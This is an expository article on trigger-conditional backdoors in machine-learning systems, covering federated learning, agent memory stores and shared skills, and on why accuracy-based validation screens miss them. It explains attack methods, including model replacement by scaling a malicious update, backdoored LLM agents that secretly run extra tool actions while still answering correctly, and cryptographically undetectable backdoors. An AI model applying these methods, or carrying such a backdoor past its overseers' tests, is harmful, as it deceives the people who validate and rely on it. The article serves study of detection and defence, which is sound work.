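# Trigger-conditional backdoors and why accuracy-based validation admits them

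## Backdoors, triggers and validation screens

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning system to appear only under a chosen condition. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues planted one in an image classifier that many participants were training together (*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, 2018). The classifier labelled cars with racing stripes as birds but scored as well as before on ordinary photographs, so an operator who judged it by its test score would have had no reason to withdraw it.

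A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. The racing stripe is a natural feature of the scene, so nobody has to tamper with the photograph. Other triggers need some preparation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including a small patch added to an image and, for face recognition, physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. In text, a trigger can be the opening of a sentence, which a phone keyboard's word predictor then completes with a word the attacker chose.

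Two numbers describe a system with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks without the trigger that the system gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered tasks on which the planted behaviour occurs. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write both as simple fractions. Take a classifier $f$, a test set $D$ of ordinary inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, a set $X^*$ of triggered inputs, and the label $y_t$ that the attacker wants for them:

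$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x\in X^* : f(x)=y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary photographs right and labels 48 of 50 striped cars as birds. Its clean accuracy is 92% and its attack success rate is 96%. The two rates are measured on different inputs, so the attack success rate can rise from zero to nearly 100% while clean accuracy stays the same. Andreina and colleagues point out that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate, which they call backdoor accuracy, because only the attacker knows which inputs belong in $X^*$. Researchers can report it because they planted the backdoor themselves.

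Backdoors differ from plain sabotage, which aims to make a system do badly at everything, or at enough things that people stop using it. NIST calls such sabotage availability poisoning, and its earliest examples include attacks that made spam filters throw away legitimate mail. Someone planting a backdoor would rather avoid a general fall in accuracy, because it invites an investigation. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) similarly distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which raises the error rate indiscriminately and ends in a denial of service, from targeted poisoning, which includes backdoors and leaves the error on other test examples unaffected.

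NIST considers any poisoning attack difficult to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter. The case closest to a backdoor probably occurred at VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, where someone submitted variants of one ransomware family to make the malware classifier misclassify that family.

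An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, without tampering with the model itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that a backdoor moves the boundaries a model draws between classes, whereas an adversarial example exploits the existing ones. In their example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor in the cars' shared model would make them misread the advertisement without any alteration. Some backdoors also require a change to the input, such as a patch on an image, but they work only because someone has already tampered with the system. That tampering can happen while the system is in use. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, participants who train a shared model together keep updating it throughout its deployment,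 so an attacker among them has repeated chances to plant a backdoor.

### Federated learning

Much of the research on this problem concerns federated learning, in which many participants train on private data and a server averages their changes to a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Phones hold data that would improve a keyboard's word predictor or a photo app, but people have good reasons not to upload it, since what they type includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning therefore keeps the data on the phone and sends the model there to be trained.

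Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of participants and sends them the current model. Each one trains that model for a while on local data and sends back an update, meaning the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the shared model and starts again with a new subset. In the notation of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, with $n$ participants overall, $m$ of them in this round, shared model $G^t$ and local models $L_i$,

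$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - G^t\right)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves in one round. At $\eta = n/m$ the new model is the average of the local ones, and smaller values keep more of the old model. With 100 participants and $\eta = 1$, for example, the server adds one hundredth of each update it receives. McMahan and colleagues also weight each participant by its number of training examples, so a heavy user of the app counts for more than an occasional one.

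Participants' data differ because each set records one person's use of one device, and no single set represents the population. Local models trained by honest participants fit their owners' habits too closely, drift away from the shared model and do poorly on general tests. They produce an accurate model only when averaged. An odd-looking update is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The server has little other evidence, because it has access to neither the data nor the training, and the frameworks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined did not check that participants had trained as instructed.

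In many designs the server does not see the individual updates either, because an update can reveal private information. In a word predictor, for instance, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so a list of the changed parameters is close to a list of the words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides each participant's update from the server and reveals only the sum. The server could still learn that at least one person in the group typed a particular word, but not who.

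At its core, the protocol uses random masks that cancel when the server adds the messages. Suppose two phones hold the numbers 12 and 30, and arithmetic wraps round at 100. The phones privately agree on a random number, such as 57. The first phone adds it to 12 and sends 69. The second subtracts it from 30 to get −27, which wraps round to 73, and sends the result. The server can learn nothing about either number from its message alone, but the two messages add up to 142, which wraps round to 42, the true sum. With more phones, each pair agrees on its own mask. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and a way to recover when up to a third of the phones lose their connection partway. Masking adds a moderate amount of traffic. For about a thousand users and a model of about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

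The masking that protects an honest user's typing also prevents the server from inspecting a malicious update. If a backdoor is later found in the shared model, the server cannot trace it to the participant who sent it.

### Retrieval stores and skills

Outside contributions can also enter a system without any training. An agent here means a large language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as a database or a web browser. Many agents draw on a retrieval store, a collection of texts or past experiences from which the agent fetches the entries most similar to its current task. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual mechanism, in which the store holds earlier requests paired with their solutions. An encoder, a smaller model, turns each stored request and each new one into a list of numbers. The system picks the few stored requests whose numbers are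 closest to those of the new request and adds them, with their solutions, to the language model's input as worked examples before the model chooses its next action.

A bad entry in such a store does not change the model's parameters and has an effect only when the system fetches it. In the backdoor that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker wants triggered requests to produce a particular harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent or the deletion of a patient's record by a hospital agent, and wants the output on every other request to stay unchanged.

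A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a type of task. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the format, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2025 and later published as an open standard. At start-up, the agent receives only the name and a short description of each installed skill. When a task seems to call for a skill, the agent reads its main instruction file and may then open other files or run a script from the folder. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in. The agent can run the skill's script without first reading the code. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing the code and instructions of any others.

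Memory entries and skills both normally behave conditionally. A memory entry is supposed to matter for only some requests, and a well-made skill keeps its rarely needed parts out of the way until they are needed. That makes it hard to treat the fact that a part acts only in unusual circumstances as a warning sign.

Agents share such material because working separately wastes a lot of effort. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SkillClaw* that different users' agents run into the same failures, often something as small as a wrongly formatted argument in a tool call, find a fix after several attempts, and then lose it when the session ends. One user's history is seldom enough to tell a fix that works generally from one that suited a single case. Their system collects records of many users' sessions, has a central agent rewrite the skills based on them, and sends the new versions to everybody.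 Pooling experience this way lets agents learn faster than they would alone, but it also means that anything that gets into the pool can reach every agent.

### The screen

Whoever runs a shared model, store or skill library has to decide what to let in, and testing is the obvious way to decide. A validation screen is a test that admits a contribution if performance on trusted tasks does not fall, or improves. The tasks make up the trusted validation set: they have known answers, and the contributor does not control them. Writing $V$ for that set, $\text{acc}_V$ for accuracy on it, $c$ for the contribution and $\tau$ for a threshold, the rule is to admit $c$ if

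$$\text{acc}_V(\text{system with } c) - \text{acc}_V(\text{system without } c) > \tau$$

A threshold slightly below zero admits contributions that make no measurable difference, and allows for small drops in accuracy due to chance. This matters with small validation sets, since on 100 tasks a single changed answer moves accuracy by a percentage point. A threshold of zero admits only contributions that improve accuracy, which is roughly how Ma and colleagues admit a rewritten skill. Other variants rank contributions and have no fixed threshold. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* describes one in which the server computes the shared model with and without each participant's submission, compares the error rates on a small validation set, and discards the submissions that raise the error most. It discards as many submissions as its upper estimate of the number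 of malicious participants.

The rule is attractive because it does not depend on how a contribution was made or what it looks like inside, so it can be used for a million parameter changes or a page of instructions. It also catches honest mistakes as readily as attacks. Its main requirement is a validation set that resembles the work the system will do. This is hard to get in federated learning, which exists for cases where the useful data are on people's phones and the data a server can easily get are different. Secure aggregation is a further obstacle, because a server that never holds an individual update cannot leave one out to see what changes. It can still compare the averaged model with the previous round's.

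The screen is good at catching contributions that do general harm. NIST says that availability attacks are usually detectable from standard performance metrics, such as accuracy, because they damage those metrics so much. An early experiment shows how large this damage can be. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, tested a screen called Reject On Negative Impact, using SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts to filter out legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

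To screen an email, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 20 messages, trained it again on the same 20 plus that email, and compared the mistakes on 50 validation messages, half of them spam. They averaged the results over five fresh samples. Adding a dictionary email always reduced the number of legitimate messages correctly recognised by at least 6.8, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails they tried reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures caught all the attack emails and raised no false alarms. The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary, but the result makes sense because an email that distorts how the filter scores nearly every common word will cause visible errors on almost any sample of mail.

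The same screen, Reject On Negative Impact, could not tell the emails used in a narrower attack from ordinary spam. The attacker knows roughly what one future email will contain, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing the words likely to appear in it. The harm is confined much like a backdoor's, but the attack is not quite a backdoor because it targets one expected message and has no trigger that works on any input. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails. Nelson and colleagues attribute the screen's failure to the damage falling on a message that has not arrived yet, so the mail available for testing may show no sign of it.

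## What a finite test can reveal about a rare trigger

Any validation screen's test may not include a rare trigger, just as the spam filter's test may not have included that future email. When the trusted tasks are a random sample of the system's work, a short calculation gives the probability that they leave out the trigger.

### The sampling limit

Let $q$ be the share of tasks that carry the trigger. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on tasks without the trigger and on tasks with it, weighted by how common each kind is:

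$$\text{acc} = (1-q)\,\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} + q\,\text{acc}_{\text{triggered}}$$

A successful backdoor does not change accuracy on clean tasks. At worst, it makes every correct answer on triggered tasks wrong, so overall accuracy falls by at most $q$, the fraction of tasks that carry the trigger. If one task in 10,000 carries it, the score can drop by at most 0.01 percentage points, however serious each failure is. A backdoored contribution that also improves ordinary performance by more than that will raise the score.

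A drop this small is hard to measure, and most tests will not contain a triggered task at all. A randomly drawn task lacks the trigger with probability $1-q$, so $n$ independent draws all lack it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q$ = 1 in 10,000 and $n$ = 1,000, about 90% of tests contain no triggered task. The other 10% usually contain just one, and getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. This is much smaller than the standard error, the typical distance between a score on random tasks and the true accuracy. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points.

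| Share of tasks with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests include none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |
| None | 100% | no number is enough |

The last column comes from setting $(1-q)^n$ to 5%, which gives roughly $n = 3/q$. With that many tests, the tester will probably encounter the trigger but may not notice it. On average, 30,000 tests will include about three triggered tasks, but also about 3,000 ordinary mistakes, and nothing distinguishes the three from the rest. The tester would need about 36 million tests for the drop in the score to reach even twice the standard error, because the number required grows with $1/q^2$.

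The bottom row of the table is probably the usual case when an attacker chooses the trigger freely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm builds in a backdoor that approves any application with a particular slight alteration, for instance in the last digits of the amount, and then sells the alteration to applicants. The bank checks the classifier on held-out applications from ordinary customers. If none of these customers has bought the alteration, $q$ is zero in the bank's data, and the bank will learn no more about the backdoor from a million ordinary applications than from a hundred.

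### Comparing the same tasks before and after

A screen can run the system with and without the contribution on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such comparisons question by question instead of comparing two overall scores, which can make the estimated difference much more precise. Suppose both versions get 90% of 1,000 tasks right, and the contribution changes the outcome on 20 tasks, fixing ten and breaking ten. If the two versions had run on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.3 points. On the same tasks it is $\sqrt{0.02/1000}$, or about 0.45 points, because only the tasks with changed outcomes add noise.

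Language models also add noise, since the same model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two scores must be to differ significantly on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the threshold is 11 points in an unpaired comparison at the usual 5% level. Comparing results problem by problem lowers it to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. The remaining noise comes mostly from the choice of questions, which repeating the same questions cannot reduce.

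Pairing and averaging make the measurement more precise on the tasks in the set, but they do not add tasks. If none of the 1,000 tasks carries the trigger, the two versions may give identical answers, and the paired comparison then yields a difference of zero with an estimated standard error of zero. Even so, 1,000 unchanged answers show only, with 95% confidence, that the update changes fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 answers. This does not rule out a backdoor that affects 1 task in 10,000, which is thirty times rarer.

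Reusing one validation set in every round has the same weakness. If the set lacks the trigger in the first round, it lacks it in all later rounds, so the chance of never testing the trigger stays at 90%. With 1,000 fresh tasks in each of 100 rounds, that chance falls to about 0.005%, provided the backdoor remains in the model and $q$ is not zero. But this requires 100,000 tasks with known answers, and the tester must still recognise the triggered failures among the ordinary ones.

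### Harm that leaves the answer correct

All of this assumes that a triggered task produces a wrong answer, but an agent can answer correctly and still do damage by sending messages, changing files or calling other programs. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose backdoor responds to a detail of their circumstances, such as a system prompt that gives the user's location as Reykjavik. The backdoor makes the agent use its tools to carry out a separate task. If the agent also completes the user's request, a test that scores only the answer will count a success.

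In the formula, $\text{acc}_{\text{triggered}}$ does not fall, so overall accuracy is the same for every value of $q$. The system would get full marks even if every task in the validation set carried the trigger. Neither more tests nor pairing helps. The tester instead has to record what the agent did during each task and compare that with what the task required. Shared skills make this a practical concern, because a skill's script can do something harmful and still return the right output.

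This second blind spot is independent of the first. A test can reveal the backdoor only if the trigger occurs during the test and the test records the agent's actions, not just its answers.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester who has a copy of the model can search for the trigger instead of waiting for a triggered task to turn up, either by choosing inputs deliberately or by using the model's weights to work out which inputs to try. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) give two theoretical arguments that such a search can fail. Their paper, *Attack of the Tails*, is mainly about planting backdoors on edge cases, which are natural inputs so rare that training and test sets are unlikely to contain them.

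Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that even when the tester has such a network $f$ and knows the true function $g$ that it should compute, deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree on every input in the cube $[0,1]^n$ is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked for every network would therefore also solve a very large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

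The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has $n$ variables, each true or false, and $m$ clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the network, each input coordinate stands for a variable, with 1 as true and 0 as false. One unit measures how far the coordinate lies above one half, and another how far it lies below. For each clause, the network adds the three relevant measurements and caps the total at 1, giving $f_i(x)$. Its output is

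$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\Big)$$

The true function $g$ is zero everywhere. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, each $f_i$ equals 1 at the corresponding corner of the cube, and so does $f$. Conversely, suppose $f$ is positive at some point. Moving each coordinate to the nearer end of its range never lowers $f$, so $f$ is also positive at a corner. Every $f_i$ is 0 or 1 at a corner, so all must be 1 there, and that corner gives an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Anyone who can tell whether $f$ differs from zero anywhere can therefore solve 3-SAT.

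In the same construction, positive outputs can be very rare under random sampling. If only one assignment solves the puzzle, every input with a positive output lies in the half-width cube around that corner, which occupies $2^{-n}$ of the full cube. With 30 variables, that is less than one input in a billion.

Proposition 1 is weaker than it may sound, though. It counts any disagreement with the truth as a backdoor, and every real classifier makes ordinary mistakes, so even a perfect test would report a backdoor in nearly every model. The proposition also concerns only the worst case. Unless all those other problems are easy too, no efficient method works on every network, but the networks people actually train may still be easy to check. Many large 3-SAT puzzles are easy to solve, even though 3-SAT is hard in the worst case.

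Proposition 2 is about searches that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input changes the output fastest. Wang and colleagues describe two functions that differ only in a region whose share of all inputs shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. Both functions are zero everywhere outside it. A search that starts there finds no difference between the outputs and no slope to follow, so it can reach the region only by chance.

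As printed, the proof contains an error. It defines the region as the inputs whose average coordinate is at least 1/2, and the appendix bounds its measure by $e^{-n/2}$. But for inputs spread evenly over the cube, the average is above one half exactly as often as it is below. The region fills half the cube, and a random test would land in it every second time. The inequality that the proof cites, Hoeffding's, limits how often an average exceeds its expected value by some margin $t$:

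$$P\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \ge \frac{1}{2} + t\Big) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With a threshold of 1/2, the margin is zero and the bound is 1, which is trivial. A threshold of 3/4 gives a margin of 1/4 and a useful bound of $e^{-2n/16} = e^{-n/8}$. Let $f$ be zero everywhere and $g(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 3/4,\ 0)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average coordinate. The two functions agree wherever the average is at most 3/4, and they differ by 1/4 at the corner where every coordinate is 1. With 100 coordinates, they differ on fewer than 4 inputs in a million. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, they differ on fewer than 1 input in $10^{42}$.

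With that correction the proposition holds, but it covers only testers who look at outputs and their slopes. Each function here is a single unit, so anyone who reads the weights and threshold of $g$ can see immediately where it becomes positive. The example therefore does not show that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who examines how the model works.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

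Goldwasser and colleagues use cryptography to prove a stronger result. In their definition, an honest training method produces one classifier, and a dishonest trainer produces another along with a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the dishonest classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. An accuracy test is itself an efficient algorithm, so if the honest method produces accurate classifiers, a dishonest method with an undetectable backdoor must do so too.

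The more general of Goldwasser and colleagues' two results concerns testers who can only submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. It uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, and inputs that pass the check receive the answer the trainer wants. This barely affects clean accuracy because practically no ordinary input contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a tester without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree, so inventing inputs works no better than sampling them.

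This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on that assumption. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. Such a tester might well notice the check and reject the model for it without ever finding a trigger.

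Goldwasser and colleagues' result against testers who can see the weights is narrower. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To tell these numbers from properly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer relies on a different hardness assumption. They call the result a proof of concept because in practice people usually go on to train all the layers.

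In both results the attacker trains the whole model, like the firm in the bank example, so the results apply most directly to models that an organisation buys or downloads ready-made. A participant in federated learning has much less control, because the server chooses the starting weights and averages each update with many others. The theorems do not show that a backdoor planted through one such update would be undetectable. Someone who contributes a memory entry or a skill does not change the weights at all.

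*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the result for testers who see the weights and extends it to deep networks, but only under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Honestly trained and backdoored models are then so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing which is which, and their accuracy can differ by no more than the same small amount. This backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different input that gets almost the same output.

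Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an outsider without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the ones the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even though it may be undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) propose backdoors for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as more practical, but say they rest on different assumptions and on computational or empirical notions of undetectability, which are weaker.

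### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defence may still work against a backdoor that cannot be detected. One of the 2022 paper's authors, Or Zamir, compared such a defence to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops a defence of this kind from an older idea called self-correction.

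A program that adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, can still be used to add reliably. To compute 17 + 31, the user picks a random number, say 60, and runs the program on 17 + 60, which gives 77, and on 31 − 60, which wraps round to 71. The user then runs it on 77 + 71, which wraps round to 48, the right answer. The random number spreads the inputs over the program's whole range, so they are unlikely to be ones it gets wrong. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs are faulty.

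In the machine-learning version of the procedure, the defender queries the model on other inputs and works out the answer from those. If the true relationship is close to linear, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the original input, each of which looks like an ordinary random input. The model's answers at both points are probably correct, even if its answer for the original input would be wrong. The defender extends the line through these two answers to estimate the answer for the original input, repeats this several times and takes the median. Corrupting the model's answer for one particular input doesn't help an attacker, because the defender never queries the model on that input.

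The method reduces precision, and in the basic version errors can grow in proportion to the number of input coordinates. It also requires the true relationship to be of a suitable kind. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for functions close to linear functions, to polynomials, or to a class that includes shallow decision trees. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that something similar might work for real models. Photographs and text do not obviously fit any of these classes.

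An accuracy test is appropriate here because the method requires a model that is accurate on average. The defender can easily check this with a random sample of tasks, without having to rule out a backdoor.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a defender inspects each input as it arrives and must decide whether it is a trigger. The attacker picks an original function, the trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then produces a changed function. This function must differ from the original at the trigger, and may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with its trigger, and must say which.

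With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions the attacker may use. The defender collects the function's outputs on a few random inputs, uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Rarity helps the defender here because the same small $\varepsilon$ that keeps a backdoor out of a validation set also keeps it out of these samples, so the predictions reflect the original function.

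With realistic computing power, the defence works whenever the functions can be learned efficiently from examples. It fails for general circuits of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker free to choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor, and real attackers usually do choose the trigger.

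### Why many real backdoors can still be found

The hardness proofs show that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, but not that an attacker using ordinary methods will produce one. Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models came from training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot produce cryptographic hiding.

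Suppose the model can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs only from the labels of its training examples. If training succeeds, the model recognises new triggers, so it has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If nobody could learn the rule efficiently from examples, the defender could not learn it, but the attacker could not have planted it this way either.

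Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same mathematical form, one learnable and one designed to be hard. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models applied the learnable rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, or chance level. The models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the hard rule to new ones.

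The theorem does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, which is the situation the sampling arithmetic describes. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing method that infers likely triggers from a model's weights. For rules that required several particular strings to appear together, the method produced good enough examples for up to eight strings, though it needed some extra samples. With ten strings it mostly failed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, such as a federated participant who can submit any numbers as an update.

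Practical scanners use the traces that training leaves in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then ranks the strings that recur in them as possible triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because the clean sample was so small, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20% would be consistent with this result, by the arithmetic used above. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

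A search can be useful even when it does not find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a public model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt opens with a particular deployment tag. The prompts the method ranked highest were about deployment. None of them activated the backdoor, so scoring the model's answers to them would have revealed nothing wrong, but an investigator could use their topic to decide where to look for the trigger.

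## Model replacement in federated learning

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the first full account of what an attacker in federated learning could do by submitting any numbers as an update. In their experiments, a method they called model replacement used one update in one round to plant a backdoor in the shared model without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Later researchers found that simple defences stop the original form of the attack, and several doubt that anyone could carry it out against a deployed system. It is still a very clear example of how a shared model can acquire a backdoor and keep its test score.

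### How averaging dilutes an update, and how size reverses this

The simplest way to attack is to put mislabelled examples into one participant's training data, such as photographs of striped cars labelled as birds, and let the normal training run. This is called data poisoning, and averaging makes it weak. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker ends up with, and let $u_i$ be the update from honest participant $i$. The averaging formula then becomes

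$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(X - G^t\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest } i} u_i$$

The shared model moves only a fraction $\eta/n$ of the way towards $X$, which is one hundredth in the earlier example with 100 participants. The server usually picks other participants in the next rounds, and their updates pull the model back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a data-poisoning attacker made very slow progress even when the server selected the attacker often.

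However, plain averaging shrinks every update by the same factor and puts no limit on how large an update can be to begin with. If the attacker's update is larger by exactly the factor that averaging removes, the two effects cancel:

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest } i} u_i$$

The old model $G^t$ has dropped out of the equation. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel each other, so their sum is small and the new shared model is roughly $X$. Suppose one parameter is 2.0 in the shared model and 2.5 in $X$. If the server multiplies each update by one hundredth, an ordinary update of 0.5 moves the parameter to 2.005, while an update of 50 moves it to 2.5. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues derive the same result in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) for a server that gives more weight to participants with more data, also assuming that training has nearly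 converged.

A server that could inspect individual updates might well flag one a hundred times the normal size, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum.

### Why clean accuracy survives

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the attack as learning two tasks at once. The attacker starts from the current shared model, which already does the main task well, and trains it on a mixture of correct examples and backdoor examples. The training penalizes errors on both, so the resulting model, $X$, does both tasks well. After $X$ replaces the shared model, the new shared model has the backdoor and $X$'s accuracy on clean inputs.

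The two tasks hardly conflict, because a backdoor that affects only striped cars changes almost no other answers. But some backdoors can lower clean accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a small pattern of pixels that works as a trigger on any image, and the attacker needed far more correctly labelled examples. Without them, the model labelled most images as birds, which any accuracy test would reveal.

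A second part of the explanation, plausible but less certain, is that large neural networks have more capacity than their main task needs, which leaves room for a backdoor. Sun and colleagues call this a conjecture. In their experiments, backdoors that covered more varied inputs were harder to plant, as one would expect if capacity were limited. But honest participants also held correctly labelled examples of the same inputs, and training on these could have undone the backdoor.

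Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the usual measures of model quality capture how well a model has learned its main task, but not what else it has learned. A validation screen that compares the shared model before the attack ($G^t$) and after it ($X$) will measure a difference close to zero, because both do the main task about equally well. With a threshold slightly below zero, the screen will usually admit $X$. A threshold of zero might reject it, but late in training it would also reject many honest rounds, since these no longer improve the model much either.

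### The experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used two tasks that were already standard in research on federated learning.

| | Image classification | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | Reddit posts from one month |
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Selected in each round | 10 | 100 |
| Size of model | 2.7 million parameters | 10 million parameters |
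| Planted behaviour | Labels cars with a certain feature as birds | Completes a certain sentence with a chosen word |

In the image task, the triggers were green paint, racing stripes and a striped wall behind the car. CIFAR-10 contains only 30, 21 and 12 such photographs respectively, and the researchers ensured that no honest participant had any of them. In the word-prediction task, each participant was one Reddit user, with 247 posts on average. The researchers measured clean accuracy for this task on 5,034 posts from the previous month.

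In the main experiment, the attacker took part in one of 100 rounds. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100% immediately, and accuracy on the main task did not change. Data poisoning in a single round failed to plant the backdoor. For each image trigger, however, the researchers kept only three photographs out of the attacker's training data and made 1,000 test images from them by rotating and cropping. The success rate near 100% therefore shows that the backdoor worked on variations of three pictures, and is weaker evidence of how reliably the model would mislabel striped cars in general.

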